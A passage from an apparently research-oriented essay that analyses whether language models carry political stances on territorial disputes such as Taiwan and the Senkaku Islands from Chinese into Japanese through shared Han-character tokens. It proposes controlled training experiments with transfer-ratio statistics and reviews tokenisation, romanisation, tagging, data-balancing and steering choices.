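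It doesn't count against a smaller leak. A model's score in Japanese can be written as

s_ja = n_ja + t_ja

where n_ja is the score it would have had without any influence from Chinese text, and t_ja is the change due to that influence. Only the sum is visible. The even split on the Senkaku Islands could mean that Chinese text had no effect. Or Japanese text alone might have produced a clear preference for Japan, which Chinese text then cancelled.

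Korean is a useful comparison only if n is about the same in both languages, and for these islands it may not be. South Korea has its own territorial dispute with Japan, so Korean writers may have less sympathy for Japanese claims. That would raise the Korean score and could hide an effect of shared characters in Japanese. Goguryeo is a useful check because that dispute is between China and Korea. Korean answers still took China's side six times and Japanese answers four, but with so few answers a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

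Separating n from t requires training a model and measuring what changes. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues did this with over 1,000 models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), but their Japanese and Chinese tests were general-knowledge exams, which don't measure a model's stance on territorial disputes.

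## An experiment that would separate script from the other explanations

No published study appears to have trained a political stance into a model in one form of Chinese, measured it in Japanese and controlled for script. Xu and colleagues used value directions taken from Chinese to change answers in several languages, but they did not train models or compare scripts. Weeber and colleagues trained opinions into models, but only in English, and they tested only Western European languages.

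*MET* (2026) has a more suitable design, in which a model's moral reasoning is trained in one of six languages at a time and tested in the others. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, while training in either Korean or Hindi, which both put the verb last, raised the score in the other by 2.1. However, Japanese was not among the six, and the scores measure the quality of a model's moral reasoning, not the side it takes.

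*ECLeKTic* (2025) covers Chinese and Japanese but tests only facts. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages. Among the questions Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in the original language, it got more right in translation when the two languages shared a script. Transfer between Chinese and Japanese was high compared with transfer from Japanese to other languages. This fits the shared-token view, but the study did not control the model's training data, and Chinese and Japanese also share vocabulary.

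*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) converted text in seven languages, including Japanese and Korean, to Latin letters, changing nothing else, and trained new models on it. The grammar of one language then had more influence on how the models handled another. An experiment on stances could also change only the script.

### Three copies of one model

The experimenters would train three copies of one model on the same Chinese documents, which all argue for the same positions. The first copy would get the documents in Simplified characters, the second in Traditional characters, and the third in private tokens, where each token is given a new number that no other text uses.

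A program can produce the Simplified version from the Traditional one by converting each character, as Ko did for test questions. The reverse conversion is riskier, because the program would have to guess which Traditional character a merged form such as 发 stands for.

The private tokens would take the most compute, because the experimenters would have to pretrain their own base model. Gaber and colleagues showed how to renumber a text, but a model cannot read the new numbers unless it has been trained on them. The experimenters would have to renumber a random share of the Simplified documents in the training data, including punctuation and digits, since sharing only the most frequent tokens was enough to restore much of the transfer between the two copies of English. The model would also have to be large enough to produce consistent opinions. The smallest one that passed Weeber and colleagues'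 tests had about 3 billion parameters.

Researchers with a larger budget could vary the token overlap in steps. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* compares full overlap, no overlap and an overlap of exactly 1,000 tokens. If shared tokens carry stances, transfer to Japanese should rise with each increase in overlap.

Writing the Chinese in pinyin would take far fewer resources than using private tokens, but it would change too many other things. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* reports that up to 77 Chinese tokens turn into the same pinyin form without tone marks, and up to 41 with them. Pinyin would also make Chinese share new tokens with English and Vietnamese.

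The first documents should cover invented disputes, such as which of two made-up provinces owns a made-up island. The model has no existing stance on these, and no Japanese newspaper has contradicted the position. A second round could use real disputes, where Japanese text does contradict the position. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how to train false facts into models, documents worked much better when they were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly. Realism and the apparent credibility of their sources mattered less.

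Three more copies, one for each form of Chinese, would read the same amount of neutral text as controls.

### The transfer ratio

The experimenters would give each copy the same statements in the form of Chinese it was trained on, and then in ordinary Japanese, kana-only Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and English. Kana-only Japanese has no Han characters, but it keeps Japanese vocabulary and grammar and is still easy to recognise as Japanese. Korean and Vietnamese have many Chinese loanwords but are written without the characters. English has few Chinese loanwords and no Han characters.

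If s is the average stance score, the transfer ratio for a test language ℓ is

R_ℓ = (s_ℓ, stance copy − s_ℓ, neutral copy) / (s_source, stance copy − s_source, neutral copy)

The ratio divides the shift in the test language by the shift in the training language. A ratio of 1 means the stance transferred completely, and 0 means it did not transfer. The score before training cancels out because both copies started as the same model.

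Dividing by the source shift corrects for the possibility that a copy learns less from private tokens than from ordinary characters. Gaber and colleagues' equivalence score makes a similar correction. But the ratio is unreliable when the source shift is small. In *MET*, training in Chinese lowered the Chinese score, so a ratio would be meaningless. The experimenters should set a minimum source shift in advance, perhaps 0.2, and report the shifts alongside the ratios.

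The four views predict different patterns:

| Comparison | Shared tokens | Shared meaning | Provenance cues | Reused models or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and kana-only Japanese, after training in Simplified | Ordinary higher | Equal | Both near zero | No prediction |
| Ordinary Japanese and Korean, after training in Simplified | Japanese higher | Equal | Both near zero | No prediction |
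| Training in Simplified and in Traditional | Each mainly affects Japanese words written the same way | Same effect | Shift stays mostly in the training script | No prediction |
| Training in private tokens | Japanese ratio falls to about the Korean level | Ratios unchanged | Near zero in all five test languages | No prediction |
| Chinese and non-Chinese base models, before stance training | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Chinese base favours Beijing in every language |

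The reuse view makes no prediction for the first four rows because all the copies come from one base model. Testing it would require comparing existing base models on real disputes.

Private tokens alone can't separate the shared-token view from the provenance view. They remove the overlap with Japanese, but they also clearly mark where a text comes from, so both views predict low transfer. Comparing ordinary with kana-only Japanese is more informative, because both are obviously Japanese but only one contains Han characters. The experimenters could also test provenance directly by putting an invented publisher's name at the top of the training documents. If the Japanese answers shift only when the question mentions that publisher, the model has tied the stance to its source.

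Suppose, with invented numbers, training in Simplified Chinese shifts the score by 0.40 in Simplified Chinese, 0.24 in ordinary Japanese and 0.20 in kana-only Japanese. The transfer ratios are then 0.24/0.40 = 0.60 and 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. Five sixths of the shift in Japanese remains without kanji, which would favour shared meaning as the main route, possibly with a smaller contribution from shared tokens.

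Even that smaller contribution might not be real, because a model may simply respond less to kana-only text. The copy trained on private tokens provides a check. If its ratios were also 0.60 and 0.50, the difference would have nothing to do with characters that Chinese and Japanese share. If they were both 0.50, shared tokens would be the likely cause. The best single measure of their effect is therefore

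(R_ordinary − R_kana) after Simplified training − (R_ordinary − R_kana) after private-token training

which is 0 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

### How many statements the test needs

The gap between the two Japanese shifts in the example is only 0.04, so a small set of statements could easily miss it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference δ between two conditions that use the same items. If chance variation between repeated answers is negligible, it reduces to

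n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² ω² / δ²

Here ω is the standard deviation of the difference from item to item. The two z values are about 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84, for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With a standard deviation of 0.3, which is also invented, the result is

n = 2.8² × 0.3² / 0.04² = 441

Comparing this gap between the Simplified and private-token copies would take about 882 items if the two gaps were independent and equally noisy. With the same standard deviation and 16 items, the number of pairs in Ko's test of Taiwan's status, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.21.

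These calculations assume that the items are independent, but ten statements about the same island are not. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites a standard correction that multiplies the number of items by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of items in a group and ρ is their correlation. With ten statements per dispute and a correlation of 0.2, the 441 items become about 1,235 statements on 124 disputes. Nobody could write that many good statements about Taiwan alone, which is another reason to invent disputes.

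The meaning view predicts that some differences are zero, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by setting in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. If that limit were 0.04 and the true difference were zero, 441 independent items would give about a 75% chance of confirming that the difference falls within the limit. The method also compares a model with itself, which should show no effect, and tests changes known to have an effect. Here, the experimenters could create a known effect by training a copy of the model on the stance in ordinary Japanese, then check that its Japanese answers shift.

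Adding items does not reduce the chance differences between training runs. Gaber and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their pretraining runs, so they relied on consistent trends across conditions. Stance training is much shorter, so the experimenters could train each copy several times, with the documents in a different order each time.

### A cheaper test inside Japanese

In a simpler experiment, the experimenters train two copies of any downloadable model on the same stance, one in Simplified Chinese and one in Traditional, and then question both in ordinary Japanese. They sort the questions by whether the key words, as written in Japanese, match Simplified only (台湾), Traditional only (統一), both (民主) or neither (主権). This design needs no private tokens, kana-only text or new base model.

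Experimenters can do most of the sorting with existing tables. *Chinese Characters Mapping Table of Japanese, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese* (Chu, Nakazawa and Kurohashi, 2012) matches the characters of the three standards for use in translation. A proposal published by the Unicode Consortium would add data fields linking new Japanese forms to old ones, as existing fields link Simplified to Traditional. The experimenters should still run the model's tokenizer on each full sentence, because a word written with the same characters in both languages may not form the same token.

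Let g(S, T) be the average Japanese shift on items that match Simplified after training in Traditional, with the other combinations written in the same way. The effect of matching characters is then

C = ½ [g(S, S) − g(T, S) − g(S, T) + g(T, T)]

If shared tokens carry stances, C should be positive, because each kind of training mostly affects the words it shares with Japanese. Words that match both should shift after either kind of training, and words that match neither should shift least. The meaning and provenance views predict that C will be about zero.

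Statements about independence and unification differ in more than their characters, but this matters less because the same statements appear under both kinds of training. Invented names would give more control. 青湾 ("blue bay") is written the same way in Japanese and Simplified but not Traditional, while 青門 ("blue gate") is written the same way in Japanese and Traditional but not Simplified. If the experimenters swap the two names between disputes in half of their runs, the subject of the dispute can't explain the result.

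A result of zero would be harder to interpret than a positive one. The model has probably already learned that 湾 and 灣 mean the same thing, so a stance learned with one may reach the other and hide the effect. Short training may also change the embeddings very little. Even in pretraining, the input embeddings of Gaber and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model stayed close to their starting values. Training one extra copy of the model with fixed embeddings would show whether the transfer depends on changing them. The fine-tuning test can therefore reveal an effect of tokens at that stage, but can't rule out one during pretraining.

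### What could imitate or hide an effect

Kana-only Japanese is rare outside children's books. *EXECUTE* (2025) finds that models convert kanji to hiragana imperfectly. Conversion is difficult because about 60% of Japanese kanji have several readings, compared with about 10% of characters in Chinese, according to *YOMI-Bench* (2026). People can check every reading in a test with a few hundred items; *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2026) used hand-made readings of 3,000 sentences to score automatic conversions.

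Even correct kana can be ambiguous, as with しりつ, which can mean "private" or "municipal". Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, gave 11 models 384 Japanese questions with typing errors. Errors that badly distorted the words consistently lowered accuracy, while replacing a word with another of the same sound had little effect. They did not test kana-only text, so it is unclear how much it hurts comprehension. The experimenters should ask the model neutral factual questions in both ordinary and kana-only Japanese, with spaces between words in the kana version, and trust the stance results only if accuracy is similar. The copy trained in ordinary Japanese provides another check, because its kana-only answers should move about as much as its ordinary ones.

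Translation causes a different problem, since a Korean version of a statement may be slightly stronger than the Japanese one. Comparing two copies of the model on the same translation removes this difference only if it affects both copies equally. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a Qwen model answered much the same way in English, Spanish and French under neutral instructions, but its Spanish and English answers differed when it took on two of five Argentine political identities. If a role can change the gap between languages, stance training can too.

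A good check is to commission two independent translations of each statement and see whether the shift is the same in both. The experimenters can also translate each version back into the original language, as *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* did. Didenko and colleagues compared the lengths of their English and Russian items and found unusual ratios in five of 225. Comparing lengths takes little effort and could catch missing text.

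Training may also make a model say yes more often, which looks like a stance if every statement supports the same side. When other people edited Nvidia's Bolt to stop refusing requests, Ko found that it agreed more with statements on both sides, while its stance scores barely changed. The usual check, as in Hsiao's Index S, which Ko used, is to include a reversed version of every statement. If a is the score on a statement and r the score on its reverse, each from −1 to +1, then

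stance = (a − r) / 2 and yes-saying = (a + r) / 2

The geopolitical study shows why both are worth reporting. Mistral and Qwen had the same yes-saying score, 0.22, but only Qwen clearly favoured China. Yes-saying may be typical of language models. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 56 models in which the average scores on forward and reversed questions rose and fell together, whereas in people one rises as the other falls.

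The experiment needs reversed statements in every language, because yes-saying measured in English may not carry over to other languages. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned two-option questions about legal texts into yes-or-no questions, with "no" in place of the second option. In English, all five models answered "no" 31–203% more often than they had chosen the second option. Four of them also answered "no" more often when Braun reworded the questions so that "no" meant agreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

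A model can also choose one position from a list and write in favour of another. In one comparison that Didenko and colleagues describe, the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and the values in its free text was only 0.04. The experimenters should collect both kinds of answer, and people who don't know which copy of the model wrote each text should judge which side it takes. If only the questionnaire answers shift, the training may have taught the model little more than how to answer questionnaires. The order of the options also affects the answers, so each question should appear in both orders.

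The last problem is statistical. Asking the same question 30 times gives experimenters more information about that question, but it doesn't increase the number of questions in the sample. Didenko and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of 225 items. Treating these as 6,750 independent observations would have made the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, about 5.5 times too small. Experimenters can avoid this by averaging all answers to an item into one score before comparing conditions.

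Translations of the same item are not independent either. Miller analyzed a mathematics test with 250 questions in several languages, 2,500 versions in all. Treating each question and its translations as a group nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The experimenters should therefore calculate the difference between conditions within each item. If they estimate uncertainty by resampling their data, they should draw whole items with all their language versions, or whole disputes if several items concern the same dispute.

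## Script-level design choices that could limit or increase the transfer

Developers who build models for Japanese users have to make decisions about script without the results of such an experiment. They choose how to clean the text, which tokens to create and what form of writing the model reads. The existing studies of these choices measured accuracy or factual knowledge, not whether a political stance moved from Chinese to Japanese. The likely effects on a leak into Japanese in this table are therefore inferences:

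| Choice | If shared tokens carry stances | If shared meaning does | If models follow provenance cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalisation | Almost none | None | Almost none |
| Converting Traditional Chinese to Simplified | Varies from word to word | None | Little in Japanese, large within Chinese |
| Separate tokens for Chinese and Japanese | Large decrease | None | Small decrease |
| New Japanese tokens in an adapted model | Small decrease | None | None |
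| Tags for language or source | Little | None | Decrease, if questions have tags too |
| Latin letters in place of characters | Decrease for most words | None | Little |
| Character components | Small increase | None | None |
| Raw bytes | Unclear | None | None |

None of these choices would be likely to remove a political stance that comes from a Chinese base model or from Japanese text that a Chinese model wrote.

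### Cleaning the text

The Unicode normalisation form NFC merges duplicate Han characters, and NFKC also merges characters that differ only in format, such as half-width and ordinary katakana. Neither converts traditional 國 to simplified 国, so normalisation should hardly affect the transfer of political stances.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. Most of these tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, do not normalise text. Qwen3's tokenizer uses NFC, and the tokenizer from XGLM, an older multilingual model, uses NFKC. When the researchers wrote questions in decorative Unicode characters, accuracy fell by 53% on average but by only 11% with XGLM's tokenizer. However, a model with this tokenizer can't write such characters. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*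 (2024) gives the example of a superscript 2, which NFKC turns into an ordinary 2. The benefit is small for plain text. In *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024), normalising Hindi text raised a grammar parser's score from 87.09 to 87.38.

*SentencePiece* (2018) describes a popular program for building tokenizers. The program applies NFKC normalization by default, and developers can add their own replacement rules. A few thousand rules such as 灣 → 湾 would go much further than NFKC by converting Traditional Chinese to Simplified before the model read it.

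The model could then no longer distinguish mainland from Taiwanese text by its characters. By the earlier calculation from Ko's web sample, it would tend towards Beijing's framing 62% of the time for everyone, unless it relied on other cues, such as the regional words for "pineapple" that Lyu and colleagues tested. The gap between scripts would shrink, but people in Taiwan would get answers closer to Beijing's position.

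If shared tokens carry stances, converting all Chinese text to Simplified would affect Japanese differently depending on the word. The token 台湾 would occur in Taiwanese as well as mainland text, so its Chinese contexts would be less one-sided. Japanese would no longer share 統一 ("unification") with Chinese, because all Chinese text would use 统一. Converting all Chinese text to Traditional would instead stop Japanese from sharing 台湾, 中国 and 独立 with Chinese. That looks better for limiting transfer, but it would require guessing which Traditional character each merged Simplified character stands for. Developers would also need to keep Japanese text out of any converter to Simplified. If the converter changed 統一 and 中華 to 统一 and 中华, six of the seven political words in the earlier table would match Simplified Chinese, up from four.

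A model trained only on Simplified characters would write only Simplified, so a service in Taiwan would have to convert its answers back to Traditional, with the same guesswork. Converting only the users' questions to Simplified takes almost no work, but when Ko did this to test Nvidia's Bolt, the model's answers moved towards Beijing's position.

### Separate tokens for the same character

Developers can also give a character one token in Chinese and another in Japanese. Kallini and colleagues separated their language pairs this way, renumbering one language's tokens except those on a list of shared tokens. In such a model, 台湾 might be token 5,000 in Chinese and token 105,000 in Japanese.

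If shared tokens carry stances, giving each language its own tokens for Han characters is the most direct remedy, because training on Chinese would no longer change the embeddings that Japanese uses. Separate tokens could also help a model that relies on cues about a text's origin, since they would mark even a short phrase such as 台湾独立 as Chinese or Japanese. But the software would have to identify the language before choosing the tokens, and that phrase has no kana to show whether it is Japanese.

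Duplicating 20,000 Han tokens would make a model only slightly larger. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 4,096 numbers per embedding, and separate tables for input and output, it would add about 164 million parameters, or 2%.

A bigger problem with giving each language separate tokens is the loss of useful transfer. Kallini and colleagues trained their models in English to find the answer to a question in a passage, then tested them in Chinese. The model with all tokens shared gave exactly the right answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the model with no shared tokens. The two did about equally well in English (50.4% and 51.7%), so separate tokens removed almost all the transfer to Chinese without hurting performance in English.

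Shared tokens could bring Beijing's position on Taiwan into Japanese, but they could also bring in facts about Taiwanese companies, rivers and elections that Japanese writers rarely mention. The central trade-off is that a model with separate tokens for each language might show less Chinese influence in its answers but also learn fewer of these facts.

One compromise is to separate only some words. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) describes models of Dutch and English built this way. In one version the languages share only related words and loanwords, and in another they share only false friends, such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. A Chinese-Japanese model could share 民主 ("democracy") and separate 手紙 ("letter" in Japanese, "toilet paper" in Chinese). Separating 台湾 too would address the transfer of political stances more directly, but it would cut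 the link between the languages for most facts about Taiwan.

Another compromise is to partly tie the two embeddings. A developer who wanted moderate transfer would have to find a setting within the narrow range where Gaber and colleagues saw transfer of facts rise sharply. There is no evidence that any setting would transfer facts without also transferring stances.

### New tokens in adapted models

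Companies that adapt a released model often add tokens to its vocabulary, as the Swallow team did for Llama 2. In a Chinese base model, a new token such as 台湾の ("Taiwan's") would replace 台湾 in some Japanese sentences, and Japanese training would then shape its embedding separately. Under Swallow's method, though, the new embedding starts as the average of the embeddings of the tokens it replaces, so it would begin with part of whatever Chinese training had put into 台湾. New tokens for Traditional words such as 台灣 could similarly help a model separate Taiwanese from mainland usage.

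Giving a language more tokens doesn't necessarily isolate it. When von Rad and colleagues gave German, French and Arabic a fairer share of the vocabulary, the neurons involved in recalling a given fact overlapped more between languages. Most of this difference remained when they compared models of similar accuracy. The effect was much weaker for Chinese. Adding tokens to improve a model's Japanese might therefore slightly increase the transfer of knowledge, and perhaps of stances.

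### Tags for language and source

A tag is a marker at the start of a text that gives its language or source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting a web address before each training document, then leaving it out near the end of training so that the finished model works without one. This made training up to 33% faster. Adding a suitable address to a prompt also reduced harmful output. *MAPLE* (2026) gave models information about where a text came from. The models predicted text from their own continent best when they had this information in both training and use.

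Tagging each training document with its web address could weaken the link between Simplified characters and mainland positions, because the address would identify the source better than the script does. Tags could also separate the Japanese articles of the *People's Daily* from those of Japanese newspapers, which kana can't do because both use it. A company in Japan could then put a Japanese source tag before every question to steer the model toward the positions of Japanese sources. Tags should have less effect if the stances are stored in shared tokens, because both languages would still use the same embedding for 台湾.

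The main risk of tagging comes from questions without tags. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial grammars, tags made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short context. A model trained with tags might therefore be more likely to misjudge the source of an untagged headline or search term in kanji. Tags also make languages easier to tell apart, which reduced transfer in Blum and colleagues' experiments, so they could keep useful facts from transferring.

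### Latin letters in place of characters

Romanisation, writing a language in Latin letters, would remove Han characters from the model's input. It would also remove most of the resemblance between Chinese and Japanese political words. The spellings below leave out tones and vowel length:

| Meaning | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | taiwan | taiwan | daeman |
| China | zhongguo | chugoku | jungguk |
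| Independence | duli | dokuritsu | dongnip |
| Unification | tongyi | toitsu | tongil |
| Chinese (of the nation or civilisation) | zhonghua | chuka | junghwa |
| Sovereignty | zhuquan | shuken | jugwon |
| Democracy | minzhu | minshu | minju |

If the words were romanized, the Japanese ones would no longer look more like the Chinese ones than the Korean ones do. If shared tokens carry stances, transfer between Chinese and Japanese should decrease for most of these words. It might not decrease for "Taiwan", the only word the two languages would still spell alike, and English would share that spelling too.

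To investigate why romanisation helps models, Jung, Kim and colleagues (*Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, 2025) trained 16 small models on text in four forms: the original script, phonetic symbols, Latin letters and a cipher. The cipher moved each Latin letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. This number differed for each language, so the languages shared letters but no recognisable words.

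Latin letters gave the best average result in 11 of 12 comparisons on languages absent from the pretraining data. One model that had not seen Korean scored 52 out of 100 at finding names in Korean text in the original script, 73 in phonetic symbols, 78 in Latin letters and 76 in the cipher. Because the cipher spelled nonsense in familiar letters, most of the improvement evidently came from the familiarity of the letters.

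This matters less for Chinese and Japanese, which the study did not include. Its models replaced unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" marker, whereas most current tokenizers split them into bytes. Large models have also already learned to process both languages, and romanisation gave no consistent benefit for languages in the pretraining data.

A more relevant finding is that results were better where languages shared longer tokens and worse where they shared more single characters. By analogy, whole shared words such as 独立 may matter more for the transfer of political stances than scattered shared characters. The analogy is imperfect because a single Han character, unlike a Latin letter, usually has a meaning.

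Romanisation makes Chinese itself harder to model. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* compares small models trained on Chinese Wikipedia in characters and in pinyin with tone marks. The pinyin text needed about 10% more tokens. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 9.14 with characters to 10.53 with pinyin, measured per original character. Accuracy on a grammar test fell from 68.4% to 61.2%.

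Some of the loss is unavoidable because pinyin merges words that sound alike. 权利 ("rights") and 权力 ("power") both become *quán lì*, which is a problem for political text. The extra tokens can be avoided by starting the tokenizer from whole syllables instead of bytes, which reduced pinyin's token count to 2–13% below that of characters.

Developers could also keep the ordinary script and add romanisation beside it. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORI*, trained a multilingual model on tasks in Chinese and tested it in Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. The table gives the average scores out of 100:

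| Input | Recognising paraphrases | Finding names | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary script only | 79.6 | 37.3 | 34.0 |
| Romanisation only | 60.2 | 11.2 | 22.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 40.0 | 35.2 |
| Both, with extra training to align them | 81.4 | 44.0 | 39.8 |

Adding romanisation helped a little, and it helped more when combined with the extra training, which also mixed in words from bilingual dictionaries. Using only romanised text worked badly, probably partly because the model had learned these languages in their ordinary scripts.

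Adding romanisation to the input made the model's internal representations of Chinese more similar to those of both Japanese and Korean, with the larger increase for Korean. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to Chinese rose from 0.083 to 0.143 for Japanese and from 0.012 to 0.118 for Korean. Japanese had been about seven times as similar to Chinese as Korean was, but with romanisation it was only 1.2 times as similar. If stances followed this similarity, adding romanisation would spread a Chinese position more evenly between Japanese and Korean without reducing it in Japanese. But similar representations are weak evidence of transfer, as von Rad and colleagues showed.

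### Components and raw bytes

Breaking characters into components would increase the literal overlap between Chinese and Japanese. *Chinese-Japanese Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Using Sub-character Level Information* used a database with 394 components and 11 symbols that show how they fit together. After this split, 統 and 统 share the component 充, and 国 and 國 share the same outer frame. A program can reverse the split to recover the original text.

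Any increase in the transfer would probably be small. The water component in 湾 also appears in 法 ("law") and 治 ("to govern"), so the component's embedding can hardly contain a position on Taiwan.

A model that reads raw bytes has no token for 台湾. Every language uses the same 256 byte embeddings, which are too general to carry a stance. But 台湾 is the same six bytes in Chinese and Japanese, and later layers could learn to treat that sequence much like a token. Whether using bytes would increase or decrease the transfer is therefore hard to predict.

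Raw bytes split Chinese text into more tokens than a standard tokenizer does, so a model trained on them covers less text with the same token budget. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, a Chinese word took 5.0 tokens on average in raw bytes and 1.2 with Qwen3's tokenizer. With a budget of 100 billion tokens each, the byte model was trained on 100 gigabytes of text and the model with Qwen3's tokenizer on 411.

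*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) uses UTF-16 to reduce this overhead, since common Han characters, kana and Hangul take two bytes in that encoding instead of three. With one small vocabulary built mainly from Chinese text, the change reduced the number of tokens by 5.4% in Korean but increased it by 3.4% in Japanese. For ordinary tokenizers, the encoding should have almost no effect on the transfer of political stances, because they rarely split a character into three or more pieces. Qwen2.5's tokenizer did so for only 0.52% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters in the test text.

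### Balancing the data and testing each script

Developers can also leave the script unchanged and alter how strongly it predicts a political position. Based on the earlier counts from Ko's web sample, if a developer kept only 31% of the Simplified documents with Beijing's framing and 34% of the Traditional documents that treat Taiwan as a state, the two framings would be equally common within each script. Training would then do little to link script with position in the model.

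This would remove about 4,840 documents, more than half of those with a relevant term but less than 1% of the whole sample. The main difficulty is political, since equal numbers are no more neutral than any other ratio. A developer could avoid deleting anything by converting a copy of every document to the other script and adding it to the data. Script would then no longer predict the framing, and the model could still read and write Traditional characters, but Beijing's framing would keep its 62% majority overall.

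Balance is easier in fine-tuning, where the developer chooses the examples. If each example about a disputed subject were written in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the result would depend less on whether stances transfer on their own.

Testing a model in every script before release is useful whichever view is right, and it takes little compute. Ko's 22 pairs of statements, with three wordings of each statement in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English, would need only 660 answers. A good test would also include short kanji phrases without kana, where the provenance view predicts the most mainland influence. If the test showed a gap between scripts, the developer could first try a system prompt, which nearly closed the script gap in a modified Qwen model.

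### Steering languages together or apart

Steering, the method that Xu and colleagues used on moral dilemmas, needs no further training. *Bias Beyond Borders* used it to reduce political differences between languages, after measuring responses to Political Compass statements in 33 languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The method rotates each language's internal states to line up with those for English. It then averages the difference between neutral and biased states over L languages:

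v = (1/L) Σ (h_neutral − h_biased)

As the model writes each token, the method shifts its internal state h along this direction:

h′ = h + γ(1 − u)v

Here γ is the maximum strength and u is the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 0 to 1, so confident answers get the largest correction. (The paper prints a minus sign before the correction, which would push answers away from neutral and is presumably a slip.)

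In two models with about 7 billion parameters, steering brought the average score in most languages close to neutral and made scores more similar across languages. This is encouraging, but strong positions that cancel out can also produce an average near zero. The test's economic and social axes also don't measure views on Taiwan.

English is a questionable reference too. Before steering, its average score was −1.10 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The researchers acknowledge that their method may carry an English-language bias into other languages. In Kim and Kim's tests, English answers mostly sided with Japan on the Senkaku Islands. Aligning Chinese and Japanese with English might make their answers agree without making them neutral.

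Aligning languages more closely can also erase answers that should differ between them. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) distinguish universal questions, such as how much of the human body is water, from local ones, such as what the emergency number is. They tested four alignment methods on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. The local questions did not mention a country, so the model had to infer it from the language.

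All four methods raised the average score on universal questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, and lowered it on local ones. The method with the largest local loss gained 1.9 points on universal questions and lost 3.4 on local ones. In Chinese and Korean, some of the gentler methods also lowered the universal score. With more alignment training, the model chose American or British answers more often when the question was in another language.

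Han and colleagues then recovered part of the loss by steering at two depths. Pushing the model towards English worked best at layer 20 of 48, while pushing it towards local answers worked best at layer 28. Steering at both layers improved both kinds of answer at once, but the most strongly aligned models never fully recovered their local knowledge.

This may handle the trade-off better than separate tokens. If facts cross between languages in the middle layers and local answers depend more on later layers, a developer could keep the tokens shared and steer Japanese answers only in the later layers. This is an inference, because the study didn't include Japanese or political disputes. Steering towards local answers could also push the model's answers towards the Japanese government's position on the Senkaku Islands, so a developer who wants neutral answers would have to treat disputed questions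 differently from questions about emergency numbers.
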